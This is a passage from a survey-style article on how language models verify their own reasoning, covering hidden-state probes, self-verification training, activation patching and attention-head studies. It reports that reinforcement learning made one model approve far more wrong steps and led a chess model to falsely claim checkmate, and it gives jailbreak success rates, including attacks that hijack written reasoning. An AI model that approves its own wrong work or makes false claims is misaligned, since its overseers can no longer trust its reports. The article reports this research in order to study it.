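Even models trained only on correct solutions carried some information about their mistakes. Ye and colleagues used a probe called can-next to predict whether the model can compute the next quantity yet, based on the last layer's hidden state just after the model has named that quantity. The probe was 99% accurate across all possible quantities, but it detected only about 60% of the mistakes the model made.

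The two figures differ because the 99% includes many quantities the model would never have chosen at that point. The model's own mistakes are harder to detect because the model had just treated those quantities as ready. A probe can therefore have near-perfect overall accuracy and still miss a large share of the mistakes a checker needs to catch. The probe also involves a small trained change to the model's input layer, so it may add some information as well as read it.

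Ye and colleagues then used the probe as an external checker. The probe checked for a mistake after each sentence, and if it found one, the model went back and tried again, up to ten times per solution. In one version of the test, this raised accuracy on the hardest problems from 78% to 80%, while training on mistakes and corrections raised it to 95%. A perfect detector would have helped much more than the probe did. As with Yuan and colleagues' probe, researchers could detect signs of error that the model was not using to correct itself.

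### How accurate a check has to be

Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, worked out when imperfect checks improve a model's answers. Their model proposes a step, writes a verdict on it, and tries again if the verdict is negative. Let μ be the chance that a proposed step is right, e₋ the chance that the model rejects a right step, and e₊ the chance that it accepts a wrong one. One attempt produces an accepted right step with probability μ(1 − e₋) and an accepted wrong step with probability (1 − μ)e₊. Since the model keeps trying until it accepts something, the step it accepts is right with probability

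μ(1 − e₋) / [μ(1 − e₋) + (1 − μ)e₊]

Let μ be the chance that a step is right before checking, e₋ the rate at which the check rejects right steps, and e₊ the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. An accepted step is at least as likely to be right as an unchecked one exactly when e₋ + e₊ ≤ 1. The two error rates add up to 1 when a coin toss decides the verdict, so any check that is better than guessing should help. For example, if μ is 0.8, e₋ is 0.1 and e₊ is 0.3, an accepted step is right 92% of the time, and the chance of getting ten steps in a row right rises from 11% to 45%.

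Wrongly rejected steps are expensive, though, because each one costs another attempt. The expected number of attempts needed to solve a problem with n steps is

n / [(1 − μ)e₊ + μ(1 − e₋)]

In the example, ten steps take about 13 attempts. If the model rejected 60% of correct steps instead of 10%, the ten steps would take about 26 attempts.

The theorem assumes unlimited attempts and retries that are as likely to be right as first attempts. Neither assumption held in the experiments, where Yu and colleagues trained transformers with 1, 4 and 16 million parameters on multiplication problems and Sudoku puzzles. On products of six- to eight-digit numbers, the smallest model rejected 37.6% of right steps and accepted 3.8% of wrong ones. These two rates add up to well below 1, but using the checks lowered the model's accuracy from 52.7% to 44.6%. It had at most 64 attempts, and it chose retries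 more randomly than first attempts, so rejecting a right step often replaced it with a worse one. The largest model rejected only 13.9% of right steps, and using the checks raised its accuracy from 65.2% to 76.7%.

Training on checks could also help when models didn't write the checks. The next table gives accuracy on the same multiplication problems when models wrote out the steps but no verdicts.

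| Parameters | No training on checks | Trained to give one verdict per step | Trained to give a verdict on each part of a step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2.0% | 52.7% | 2.2% |
| 4 million | 37.3% | 56.9% | 43.4% |
| 16 million | 65.9% | 65.2% | 65.9% |

Training on checks included more practice on the ordinary worked solutions. This can't explain the smallest model's jump from 2.0% to 52.7%, because the version that learned more detailed verdicts also had extra practice and barely improved. Yu and colleagues suggest that learning to judge steps improves the hidden states that the model also uses to produce steps. They think the detailed verdicts were too complex for so small a model.

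This is better evidence than Kang and colleagues' that training a model to check its work improves its reasoning. It still concerns only written reasoning, because the models wrote out every step of the multiplication. Yu and colleagues also trained models to answer directly, and the largest scored 1.6% on the same problems. Those models weren't trained on checks, so the experiments don't show whether such training would have helped them answer without writing the steps.

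Larger models show similar, if smaller, benefits. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 22.7% accuracy when trained to both solve problems and verify its own solutions, compared with 20.2% when trained only to solve problems. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) trained a model to improve its solutions after feedback from a verifier. The model's first attempts, before any feedback, also improved, from 36.7% to 47.7% on hard problems and from 10.7% to 14.7% on the hardest. Giving the model the beginnings of correct solutions during training, instead of feedback, helped less, which suggests that seeing more correct working doesn't account for all of the benefit.

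Reinforcement learning can improve a model's answers while making its checks less strict. Yu and colleagues rewarded their models for right final answers. The 4-million-parameter model then rejected 1.8% of right steps, down from 23.6%, but accepted 55.5% of wrong ones, up from 2.4%. Its written "correct" was therefore much weaker evidence that a step was right. When attempts are limited, wrongly rejecting a step wastes one, and the model can avoid this by approving more often. Its accuracy still rose, from 62.2% to 77.0% with checks and from 56.9% to 73.6% without them, so most of the improvement came from better steps.

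### Rewarding a model for correcting itself

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Confident First, Reflective Second*, show that rewarding the final answer can weaken a model's incentive to get the first one right. Their model answers multiple-choice questions about videos. It gives a first answer from a selection of frames, can then look at the frames again or fetch new ones, and keeps or changes its answer. Let a be the share of first answers that are right, ρ the share of wrong first answers that the second look repairs, and δ the share of right first answers that it spoils. The final accuracy is

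(1 − δ)a + ρ(1 − a) = ρ + (1 − ρ − δ)a

Each one-point gain in first-answer accuracy therefore raises final accuracy by only 1 − ρ − δ points, where ρ is the share of wrong answers that the second look repairs and δ is the share of right answers that it spoils. If ρ is 30% and δ is 10%, a ten-point gain in first answers adds only six points to final accuracy. Rewarding the improvement from first to final answer is worse, because the average reward, ρ − (ρ + δ)a, falls as first-answer accuracy, a, rises.

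Lin and colleagues compared two kinds of reinforcement learning. The ordinary kind rewarded correct final answers and gave a bonus for repairing wrong first answers. Their method, CoFiRE, gives the first answer separate credit, trains the model to keep answers that an earlier version got right, and removes the part of each update that would improve revision at the first answer's expense. Each cell of the table gives first-answer accuracy followed by final accuracy.

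| Benchmark | Before reinforcement learning | Ordinary reward | CoFiRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video-MME | 60.4%, 60.1% | 60.3%, 60.8% | 64.2%, 64.5% |
| MLVU | 65.9%, 65.5% | 65.9%, 67.8% | 69.9%, 71.2% |
| LongVideoBench | 58.3%, 57.6% | 57.9%, 61.2% | 62.3%, 65.2% |

With the ordinary reward, first answers did not improve on any of the three benchmarks, and all of the gain came from the second look. Measured by how much the second look improved on the first answer, this version did better than CoFiRE on all three, although it was less accurate.

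The weaker incentive is probably only part of the reason. In the example above, a better first answer still earns more reward on average, so first answers should still improve, only more slowly. When Lin and colleagues gave first answers their own credit and changed nothing else, first-answer accuracy on Video-MME rose by 0.7 points, out of a total difference of 3.9. They ran each configuration only once, so this rise could be chance. They attribute the rest of the 3.9-point difference mainly to both stages sharing the same weights, so that learning to revise can disturb how the model first answers.

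In Kang and colleagues' comparison, by contrast, reinforcement learning improved first answers a great deal. This may be because, by the formula, a reward for the final answer is almost a reward for the first when ρ and δ are both small. Kang and colleagues' fine-tuned models rarely turned a wrong answer into a right one, and a model that reflects on a mathematics problem has no new evidence. The video model repaired about 26% of its wrong first answers when it fetched new frames, but only 6.2% when it looked again at the same frames.

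### Training models to judge the safety of their own answers

In *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models on written checks alone. They collected the answers that three distilled DeepSeek-R1 models gave to harmful and harmless requests. They then had Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet write a critique of each answer, ending in a verdict of safe or unsafe, and trained each model on the critiques of its own answers. The training set had about 6,000 examples, and none required the model to respond to a harmful request.

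The models nevertheless gave fewer harmful answers. The table shows the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer from the 14-billion-parameter model. STAR-1, the comparison method, trains a model on examples of safe answers and the reasoning behind them.

| Type of request | Before training | STAR-1 | Trained on critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful (StrongREJECT) | 41.2% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
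| Disguised (WildJailbreak) | 44.4% | 18.4% | 6.8% |
| Disguised (Fortress) | 52.6% | 28.2% | 19.2% |
| Designed to hijack the written reasoning (HCoT) | 100% | 100% | 90% |

Training on critiques did not make the model refuse more harmless requests or do worse at mathematics. With the two smaller models, STAR-1 was slightly better against openly harmful requests, but training on critiques was better against disguised ones.

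Learning to give safe answers did not teach the models to recognize unsafe ones. Zhang and colleagues measured recognition with the F1 score, which falls when a model misses unsafe answers or raises false alarms. The 14-billion-parameter model scored 71.1 before training and 89.3 after training on critiques, but only 53.9 after training on STAR-1, even though STAR-1 improved its own answers. Random guessing scored 60.4.

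The explanations in the critiques mattered more than the verdicts for resisting disguised requests. When the researchers trained only on the verdicts, 22.4% of the WildJailbreak requests succeeded, compared with 7.6% when they trained on the explanations without the verdicts. Removing the verdicts did more to weaken resistance to openly harmful requests, whose success rate rose from 0.6% to 7.3%.

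"Internalizing" in the title means that the model learns the safety rules, not that it applies them silently. In the safety tests, models could write up to 8,000 tokens, including their thinking, and Zhang and colleagues scored only the final answer. They also used GPT-4o to judge whether the thinking examined the safety of the model's own response. On disguised requests, GPT-4o found such a check in 16.0% of replies before training and 50.4% afterwards. When the trained model made this check, its reply was safe 99.2% of the time. Practice at judging finished answers evidently made the model check its own answers more often in its written thinking.

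The written checks account for only part of the improvement. In this analysis, the overall share of safe replies rose from 30.4% to 78.8%. Those totals imply that among replies with no written check, the safe share rose from about 17% to 58%. Internal checking could explain some of that rise, but the same calculation gives about 45% for STAR-1, which made the model worse at recognizing unsafe answers. So some of the improvement probably comes from other changes, such as judging the request in writing or refusing more readily.

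One could test for internal checking by switching off the thinking and making each model choose immediately between helping and refusing. If the model trained on critiques still resisted disguised requests better than the STAR-1 model, its advantage would not depend on written checks. But it might still be recognizing harmful requests without checking a planned answer. Zhang and colleagues trained their models only on finished answers and leave open how to extend the method to checks made during reasoning.

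## Reading intermediate results and error signals from hidden states

A model that answers immediately writes no intermediate steps, so researchers look for them in its hidden states, usually with probes. If a probe can detect the carried 1 in 17 + 26, the model may have computed it. But a probe can also succeed when the model hasn't computed the carry, so interpreting the result depends heavily on the accompanying comparisons.

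### How a probing study works

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model works out the carry when it adds two numbers silently. The researcher picks a token and a layer, perhaps the equals sign after layer 20, runs several thousand sums through the model, and saves the hidden state at that point for each sum. The researcher labels each state 1 if the units carry and 0 if they don't, trains a probe on most of the sums, and tests it on the rest. The researcher then repeats this at other tokens and layers.

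For a yes-or-no label, a linear probe computes

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the hidden state, w contains one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. The function σ turns any score into a probability. Training adjusts w and b until p is high for sums that require a carry and low for the others.

Suppose two of the numbers in h are copies of the units digits, 7 and 6 for 17 + 26. A probe could give each of them a weight of 1, give everything else a weight of 0, and set b to −9.5. The score is then 7 + 6 − 9.5 = 3.5, so p is 0.97. For 51 + 32 the score is −6.5 and p is close to zero. This probe gets every carry right, but it does the addition itself, using digits the model has only copied from the question.

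Researchers can catch this by training a second probe on the input alone, without the model. Shalev Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, calls this second probe's score the copy ceiling and counts only the amount by which a hidden-state probe exceeds it. The ceiling for the carry in this example is 100%, so a linear probe could never show that the model had computed it. This is another reason to draw only limited conclusions from the carries that Dalton's probes found in Olmo-3.

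An untrained copy of the model provides another comparison. Even a network with random weights mixes its inputs, and Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews studies in which probes recovered a good deal of information from random features. A third comparison uses meaningless labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave probes random labels that they could learn only by memorizing, and defined

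selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

A probe with high accuracy but low selectivity may be accurate because it can memorize. Linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy, which is a good reason to prefer them. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), control probes with shuffled labels scored between 49.8% and 50.2% at telling whether a count was odd or even, where guessing gives 50%. Probes with the real labels scored at least 99.97%.

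Unbalanced labels can also make a useless probe look good. Suppose the label is whether an intermediate answer is right, and 90 answers out of 100 are. A probe with all its weights at zero and b = 2.2 gives p = 0.90 whatever the hidden state is. It therefore classifies every answer as right, which gives 90% accuracy but detects none of the ten mistakes. It is also perfectly calibrated, since it gives every answer a 90% chance of being right and 90% of them are.

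Averaging the accuracy on right answers (100%) and wrong ones (0%) gives 50%, which reveals the problem. AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, also reveals it. Every pair here is a tie, which counts as half, so the AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing. The can-next probe described earlier missed many of the model's own mistakes for a related reason, despite its 99% overall accuracy.

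### Silent arithmetic with and without special training

Yu (2024), in *LLMs Do Not Think Step-by-step In Implicit Reasoning*, probed Qwen2.5-72B, an 80-layer model, on problems such as

E = 8; D = E − 5; C = D + 2; B = C + 5; A = B − 1

The prompt asked for A immediately. The intermediate results are 8, 3, 5 and 10, and the answer is 9. Yu made 2,000 versions of the problem with different numbers and saved the hidden states at the last token of each prompt, averaging them over groups of four layers. Yu then trained a separate linear probe for each step and group of layers on 1,600 of the problems and tested it on the other 400.

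In the later layers, the probes could read the first value, which is stated in the problem, and the final answer. They could partly read the second value but could barely detect the third or fourth, so the answer appeared in the last layers without those steps appearing first. Yu concluded that models answering immediately rely on memory and experience rather than step-by-step reasoning.

A revised version of the study limited the claim that models skip the steps to models that had only been prompted to answer directly. Yu had added a Mistral 7B model that was taught to answer silently by removing written steps, and its hidden states did contain the intermediate results. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) found something similar in a model trained with CODI, the latent-thought method described earlier. In a two-hop task, a probe could read the intermediate value throughout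 the model's six latent thoughts.

This fits the idea that training can teach a model to do written steps internally, but Yu's two models differ in size and family as well as in training. The successful probes also need a check against the inputs, because every value in these problems is a sum of numbers in the question. A linear probe could in principle add up copies of those numbers itself, just as it could work out the carry. Yu reports no comparison with an untrained model or shuffled labels.

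The format of the problem also affected both models. The table gives Qwen's accuracy when it answered directly. When it wrote out its steps, it solved every problem in all three formats.

| Format | Three steps | Five steps |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 85% | 54% |
| Equations in reverse order | 71% | 14% |
| All numbers divided by ten | 70% | 37% |

Yu takes this fragility as further evidence that the prompted model was answering from experience, but a model that calculated step by step could show the same drop. In the original order, a model can work out each variable as it reads the line that defines it. In reverse order, it can't work out anything until it reaches E = 8 in the last line, which leaves very few tokens for all the steps. Yu also probed only the last token, so the probe could have missed intermediate results stored at the ends of the lines where the model computed them.

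Shalev Merin's experiments show that a probe can easily miss information that is present. At the last token of varied word problems, ordinary probes correctly read a digit copied from the question at most 52% of the time, even after training on 45,000 questions. A more sensitive test, which compared prompts differing only in that digit, detected it about 80% to 90% of the time on average. This is less of a concern for Yu's problems, which all share one template, because ordinary probes read the inputs almost perfectly when prompts differ only in their numbers.

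There is also little evidence, at least in a smaller model, that the results are stored on earlier lines. When Qwen2.5-7B answered two-step problems directly, it relied mainly on the original numbers in the earlier equation and hardly at all on a computed result stored there. So Yu's conclusion about prompted models may well be right, but the failed probes are not enough to establish it.

### A multiplication model taken apart

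Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, examined a silent model in much more detail. They trained the smallest network they could find that learned four-digit multiplication by stepwise internalization. It had two layers with four attention heads each and got every test problem right. After ordinary training on questions and answers, the same architecture and a 12-layer network both scored below 1%.

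Number the digits from the right, so that a_0 and b_0 are the units. One way to find digit k of the product is to add up the digit pairs that belong in that column, plus the carry r_(k−1) from the column before:

ĉ_k = Σ_(i+j=k) a_i b_j + r_(k−1)

Bai and colleagues call ĉ_k the running sum. Its last digit is the answer digit, and the rest is the next carry. The columns for 12 × 34 are as follows.

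| Column | Running sum | Digit written | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 2 × 4 = 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Tens | 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 1 × 3 + 1 = 4 | 4 | 0 |

Linear probes predicted the running sum from the second layer just before the model wrote each digit. They were much more accurate on the internalized model than on the ordinary one. Copied digits alone in that layer can't fully explain this, because a linear probe can add but not multiply, although it could roughly estimate the sum from the size of the digits.

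The attention patterns suggest where the running sum comes from. In the first layer, each head attends to a pair of digits, one from each number, and stores information about their product at the current token. In the second layer, heads attend to the tokens that hold the products needed for the next answer digit. To write the hundreds digit, for example, the model needs a_2b_0, a_1b_1 and a_0b_2. The first layer has stored a_2b_0 at the token for b_0 and the other two at the token for b_2, where the second layer reads them. The second layer gets information about the lower columns from other tokens in the same way.

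This is good evidence that the model computes in multiple steps without writing them down, but the steps differ from the ones it learned to write. For 12 × 34, its training text gave the partial products 48 and 360, but the running sums are 8, 10 and 4. The model seems to have reorganized the work into columns, so this isn't procedure transfer in the strict sense. It also writes the answer one digit at a time, so it gets a new forward pass for every column.

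Bai and colleagues also used the running sum to explain why ordinary training fails. The ordinary model quickly learned the first two digits and the last one, and later the third, but never the middle digits, which depend on many pairs spread across the question. They describe this as getting stuck without the necessary long-range dependencies. To test the explanation, they added a term to the loss, much as Balesni and colleagues did for the bridge entity:

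L = L_LM + λ · L_aux

Here L_aux, weighted by λ, is the average squared error of a linear probe that predicts the running sum from two of the second layer's attention heads. With this term added to the loss, the two-layer network reached 99% accuracy without training on written steps. Its attention patterns were similar but not identical to those of the internalized model, and one head attended to all the necessary digits at once.

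The running sum is therefore useful for a network to learn, but that doesn't prove that the internalized model relies on it. Bai and colleagues describe their reverse-engineering as partial.

Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, disputes the diagnosis, arguing that multiplication doesn't inherently involve long-range dependencies and that they arise only because the digits are laid out in a line for a transformer to process. Wei arranged the products of all pairs of binary digits in a two-dimensional grid, where every step of long multiplication involves only neighbouring cells. A network with 321 parameters learned the local rule from numbers of 2 to 6 bits, then multiplied 4,096-bit numbers correctly in every test.

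But Wei's network applies its rule repeatedly, taking 4,106 steps for the longest numbers, and its training supplied the correct next grid at every step. That is closer to written reasoning than to a silent answer from a two-layer transformer. Transformers given the same grid learned the single step but failed when they had to repeat it on larger problems. Wei's result is a fair objection to calling multiplication itself the problem, but it doesn't contradict the account of what Bai and colleagues' network does, or the finding that ordinary transformer training misses the dependencies multiplication requires.

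### Signals that an answer is right

The multiplication probes look for intermediate results. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) probed six reasoning models as they wrote, to find out whether the models also evaluate their results. They split each long piece of reasoning at words such as "wait" and "double-check", and used another language model to find the intermediate answer in each part and mark it right or wrong. The probe predicted this label from the last layer's hidden state at the end of the part. The probe could be a small neural network, but a linear one often did just as well.

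The probe for an 8-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek-R1 model had an AUROC of 0.84 on MATH, a set of competition problems. It scored 0.83 on GSM8K without further training, but only 0.63 on logic puzzles. If the model had one general signal for correctness, the probe should have transferred better to the puzzles.

The probe could also predict whether an answer would be right before the model had finished writing it. Its accuracy peaked at 79% at the end of a part, and was 14% lower a tenth of the way through and 5% lower near the end. These accuracies are hard to interpret because about 77% of the answers in the training data were right, so always predicting "right" would be nearly as accurate. The AUROC is more informative, and it also rose as the answer approached. The 83% accuracy of another probe, for QwQ-32B on GSM8K, is misleading because the probe labelled almost every answer "right".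 Its macro F1, which gives equal weight to right and wrong answers, was only 0.49, and always predicting "right" would have scored about 0.45.

A high AUROC can still come from recognizing hard problems. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, separates the two sources:

AUROC overall = λ · AUROC within problems + (1 − λ) · AUROC between problems

Here λ is the share of pairs of one right and one wrong attempt in which both attempts are at the same problem. A probe that detects only a problem's difficulty has an AUROC of 0.5 on these same-problem pairs. But if λ is 0.1 and the probe's AUROC is 0.9 on pairs from different problems, its overall AUROC is still 0.86.

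Bulut shows how large this effect can be. Across 192,315 solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a predictor that used only the success rate of other attempts at the same problem scored 0.873. Bulut also rebuilt a published type of probe that predicts success from the first four tokens of a solution. It scored 0.849 overall but 0.496 among attempts at the same problem, which is no better than guessing. Bulut expects the results of Zhang and colleagues to shrink under the same test but did not run it, and says the ends of intermediate answers may hold more information than the first few tokens.

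Some error signal seems to remain when right and wrong attempts at the same problem are compared. Yuan and colleagues gave a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model several attempts at each problem. On the 18 problems with both right and wrong attempts, their probe's average error score was 0.48 for wrong attempts and 0.28 for right ones. A distilled R1 model showed no such difference, though only 14 of its problems had mixed results. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) likewise found that early hidden states added little across questions after controlling for difficulty, but could still be used to tell a right answer from a wrong answer to the same question.

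The signal's link to training on written reasoning is less certain. Zhang and colleagues found a much weaker signal in an ordinary Llama model than in the R1 model built from the same base, and suggest that training on long reasoning strengthened self-verification. But each model processed its own text. The R1 model's text contains written checks, so its hidden states may reflect the outcome of a check it has just written. Running identical text through both models would be a fairer comparison.

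Zhang and colleagues then used the probe to stop the R1 model early. As soon as the probe gave an intermediate answer at least an 85% chance of being right, they took that answer and cut off the rest. This saved 24% of the tokens, and accuracy on MATH was 88.2%, compared with 88.6% for full-length reasoning. With a threshold of 90%, accuracy didn't fall and the saving was 19%. For the same number of tokens, stopping after a fixed number of answers gave about 82.5% accuracy, compared with 87.4% for the probe.

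The model's hidden states therefore contain information about correctness that the model doesn't use to decide when to stop. Some of this information may reflect problem difficulty, since stopping sooner on easy problems would also save tokens, and comparison with a fixed stopping point doesn't test for this. This isn't a case of checking learned in writing carrying over to silent reasoning, because the researchers used the probe to decide when the model should stop.

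### Similar hidden states in CausalFlip

Researchers can also compare whole hidden states between models without looking for a particular value. In *CausalFlip*, Wang, Zhu and Li (2026) trained three copies of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on yes-or-no questions about causes, such as whether more umbrella sales cause traffic jams during the monsoon. One copy learned from answers alone and one from written reasoning. For the third, "implicit" copy, they gradually stopped scoring the reasoning tokens, an idea borrowed from stepwise internalization.

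They then compared the copies' final-layer hidden states at the last token of the question using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

| Causal structure | Implicit and written reasoning | Implicit and answers only |
|---|---|---|
| Common cause | 0.89 | 0.12 |
| Chain of causes | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| Common effect | 0.81 | 0.09 |

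A second measure, which compares how each model arranges the whole set of questions, showed the same pattern. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the implicit model has internalized the reasoning.

This is doubtful because the measurement was taken at the final layer, where the state determines the next token. Two models that are about to write the same thing will tend to have similar states there. In the tests, the implicit model and the written-reasoning model both wrote out reasoning before they answered, while the answers-only model went straight to yes or no. The first two may have had similar states only because they were about to start the same sentence. Even if all three had answered without writing out reasoning, similar final states could just reflect similar answers, however the models had reached them.

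The training method also differs from stepwise internalization in that it removes reasoning tokens from the loss but leaves them in the text, so the model can always read them while it learns to predict the answer. A more convincing test would make the models answer immediately and compare their middle-layer hidden states on questions with the same answer but different causal structures. If the reasoning had moved into the hidden states, those states should differ according to the causal structure.

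### Readable but unused information

Even if a probe passes every control, it shows only that a hidden state contains information, not that the model uses it. Shalev Merin demonstrates the difference with Qwen2.5-7B and prompts of the form "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is". The model has to identify the country but never writes it. From layer 12 onwards, a simple classifier could identify the country from the hidden state at the prompt's last token 92% to 100% of the time.

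Shalev Merin then replaced the entire hidden state at that token with one from a prompt about a city in another country. Up to layer 20, this had no effect on the answer. The same replacement at the city's name, between layers 4 and 12, changed the answer to the other country's capital in 82% to 84% of cases. The answer depended on the country information at the city's name, and the equally readable information at the end of the prompt made no difference.

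## Removing or swapping internal parts to test whether they are used

Shalev Merin's experiment showed that a model may not use information that a probe can read. The standard way to test whether a model uses something is to change a part of the model and see how the output changes. Researchers have done this with attention heads that seem to check a model's written work, and with latent thoughts meant to replace written steps. Their conclusions depend heavily on what they replace the original part with.

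### Patching in both directions

In the earlier carry example, the experimenter patches hidden states from 51 + 32, which has no carry, into a run on 17 + 26. If the answer changes from 43 to 33, the model needs the replaced states to carry. If patching states from 17 + 26 into a run on 51 + 32 changes the answer from 83 to 93, those states are enough to produce a carry.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain why damaging a part and restoring it can give conflicting results. Suppose a check needs two attention heads, one that finds the target and one that finds the result. Damaging either head breaks the check, but when both are damaged, restoring only one doesn't repair it. If instead each head can do the whole check alone, restoring either one repairs it, but damaging only one has no effect, so an experimenter who only damaged heads one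 at a time would miss both.

They also point out that a patch reveals only the parts that handle the difference between the two prompts. The two sums above differ in all four digits as well as in the carry, so this pair alone would not be enough to identify the parts that handle the carry.

### Choosing a replacement

Suppose a head outputs 10.2 when a calculation is right and 9.8 when it is wrong, and later layers use the difference to approve or reject the result. Replacing the output with its average, 10, removes the difference and changes little else. Replacing it with zero also removes the difference, but shifts the output by about 10, 25 times the difference. The later layers have never received such a value, so the model may break down for reasons unrelated to checking. Noise can also break the model if it is much larger or smaller than normal outputs. Swapping in 9.8 from another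 run when the calculation is right tests whether the model then rejects a correct result. Real outputs are long lists of numbers, but the same reasoning applies.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) therefore favours averages and values from other runs, which remove what varies between inputs and keep what is constant. But if nine calculations in ten are right, the average is 10.16, and using it would push the model towards approval. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) avoids this by averaging over 200 trials, 50 for each combination of a right or wrong answer and a right or wrong verdict. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that three common methods can produce unnatural hidden states, even one that only moves the states along an average difference.

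### Controls and backup parts

Removing enough of a model will harm almost any ability, so experimenters also remove the same number of parts at random for comparison. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) always uses an equal number of random heads from outside the sets under study. Zhu and colleagues used eight random directions for the same purpose in their leakage experiment.

The damage should also be specific, so a model that has lost only its ability to check should still be able to add. *SMolLM* (2026) tests for specific damage in small models that write molecules as strings of symbols, in which brackets have to match. The researchers zeroed each of four heads at each of eight passes through the same block of layers, and recorded every kind of error in 2,000 molecules each time. They traced bracket matching to a single head in the larger of two models, but in the smaller one the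 biggest effects came from different heads in different training runs.

An experiment can also miss a part that matters, because other parts can compensate when it is removed. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, disabled single attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter model while it recalled facts. When they disabled layer 18 in one example, layer 20 contributed more to the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda put the compensation at about 70%, so removing a part that normally adds 10 points to the right word's score would lower that score by only about 3. A small effect therefore doesn't prove that a part is unimportant. Performance may also collapse when a part is removed even if the model wasn't using the information in it.

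### Three attention heads in a number game

*The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* (Lee, Sun and colleagues, 2025) applies these methods to a model that checks its written work. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-3B on CountDown, a game of combining three or four numbers to reach a target. Given the numbers 20, 14 and 40 and the target 28, the model writes attempts such as 40 + 14 − 20 = 34 and marks each one "(not 28)". When it reaches 40 × 14 / 20 = 28, it writes "(this works)". Training made the replies so uniform that the researchers could find exactly where the model was about to give each verdict.

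At that point, linear probes could usually distinguish successful attempts from failed ones with over 90% accuracy after the first few layers. Adding a probe's direction to the hidden states could also change the model's verdict. In one case, the model then declared success after reaching 52, although the target was 46. Lee and colleagues give only a few such examples and treat them as a side experiment.

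Lee and colleagues next looked for the source of the signal. Out of 576 attention heads, 33 gave at least a tenth of their attention to the target number when the model had just reached it. They ranked these heads by how strongly the heads' weights would activate certain feed-forward vectors, which are patterns that the feed-forward networks add to the hidden state. These vectors point in the probe's "success" direction, and many raise the probability of words like "yes" or "correct". They then disabled the heads one at a time, in order of rank, until the model could no longer approve a correct solution, which took three heads, all in layer 17.

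The test used 300 puzzles that the model had originally solved and approved. The researchers disabled the heads only when the model was about to give a verdict. Whether they disabled all 33 heads or only the three, the model nearly always rejected its correct solution and went on trying other combinations.

Disabling the feed-forward vectors alone only weakened the check. Lee and colleagues zeroed the 50 most relevant "success" vectors in each layer of the second half of the model. The probability of "this", the first word of an approval, fell from 0.98 to 0.70 or lower, but it was still the most likely word. Zeroing the "failure" vectors too had a larger effect, even though they are inactive when a solution is right. This is because inactive vectors in this model have a slightly negative weight instead of zero, and subtracting a little "failure" pushes the model towards approval. With the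 three heads off, the weights of most success vectors dropped to around zero or below, so the heads seem to activate them.

The three heads are clearly involved in the check, but the controls could have been stricter. Lee and colleagues drew the random comparison sets from the whole model, where few heads attend to the target, instead of from the other 30 heads that do. They also kept adding heads until the intervention worked, so the near-perfect result partly reflects how they chose the set. Other rankings gave different sets, for example of 8 or 17 heads, that also disabled the check, although one head in layer 17 appears in every set. They therefore describe the three heads as a necessary component of a possibly larger mechanism.

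All 300 test cases contained a correct solution, so the model might have lost the ability to compare the numbers or just become more inclined to reject. Measuring the probability of "this" after both right and wrong attempts would distinguish the two. If that probability still rose after right attempts, the model could still compare the numbers.

Reinforcement learning doesn't seem to have created this check. When Lee and colleagues gave the original Qwen2.5-3B five worked examples, it solved the puzzles in the same format. Disabling the 33 heads again made it reject nearly every correct solution, at least at first, while disabling the three heads had this effect less often. They suggest that training strengthened an existing mechanism and concentrated it in fewer heads. The leakage experiments likewise suggested that reinforcement learning can bring out an ability a model already has.

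A distilled DeepSeek-R1 model with 14 billion parameters was harder to disrupt. When the researchers disabled 351 of its 1,920 heads, it usually rejected the correct solution, then wrote "Wait" and accepted it, so it evidently had other ways to check.

In CountDown, the model has already written its result and the target is in the prompt, so checking only requires comparing two visible numbers. In one example, the numbers were 3, 87 and 38 and the target was 46. The model wrote 87 − 38 − 3 = 116 − 3 = 113 and rejected the attempt. The correct value is 46, so the model discarded a correct solution because of an arithmetic mistake that its check did not catch. Bertolazzi and colleagues found a similar reliance on surface comparison in models that judged finished solutions. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that many tasks give no target to compare with and require checks based on general knowledge.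 Their experiment also doesn't test whether a model can check a result it hasn't written down.

### Four latent thoughts in a chess model

The same methods can test whether a model with latent thoughts uses the steps that it no longer writes. *The Weight of Silence* (Kshirsagar, 2026) applied them to a chess model before and after reinforcement learning. The model, Qwen3-14B with a small set of added weights, first learned to write a five-part explanation followed by a move. Coconut-style training then replaced the first two parts with four latent thoughts, and the model still wrote the other three. Replacing a third part cut the share of legal moves to 19%, so Kshirsagar went back to the version with four thoughts.

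Reinforcement learning rewarded good moves and penalized illegal moves and false claims of checkmate. Legal moves rose from 48% to 61%, and false claims of checkmate fell from 19 in 100 positions to none. The model did not get better at finding the best move. Its move matched the first choice of the chess engine Stockfish 9% to 10% of the time throughout, about as often as a random legal move would.

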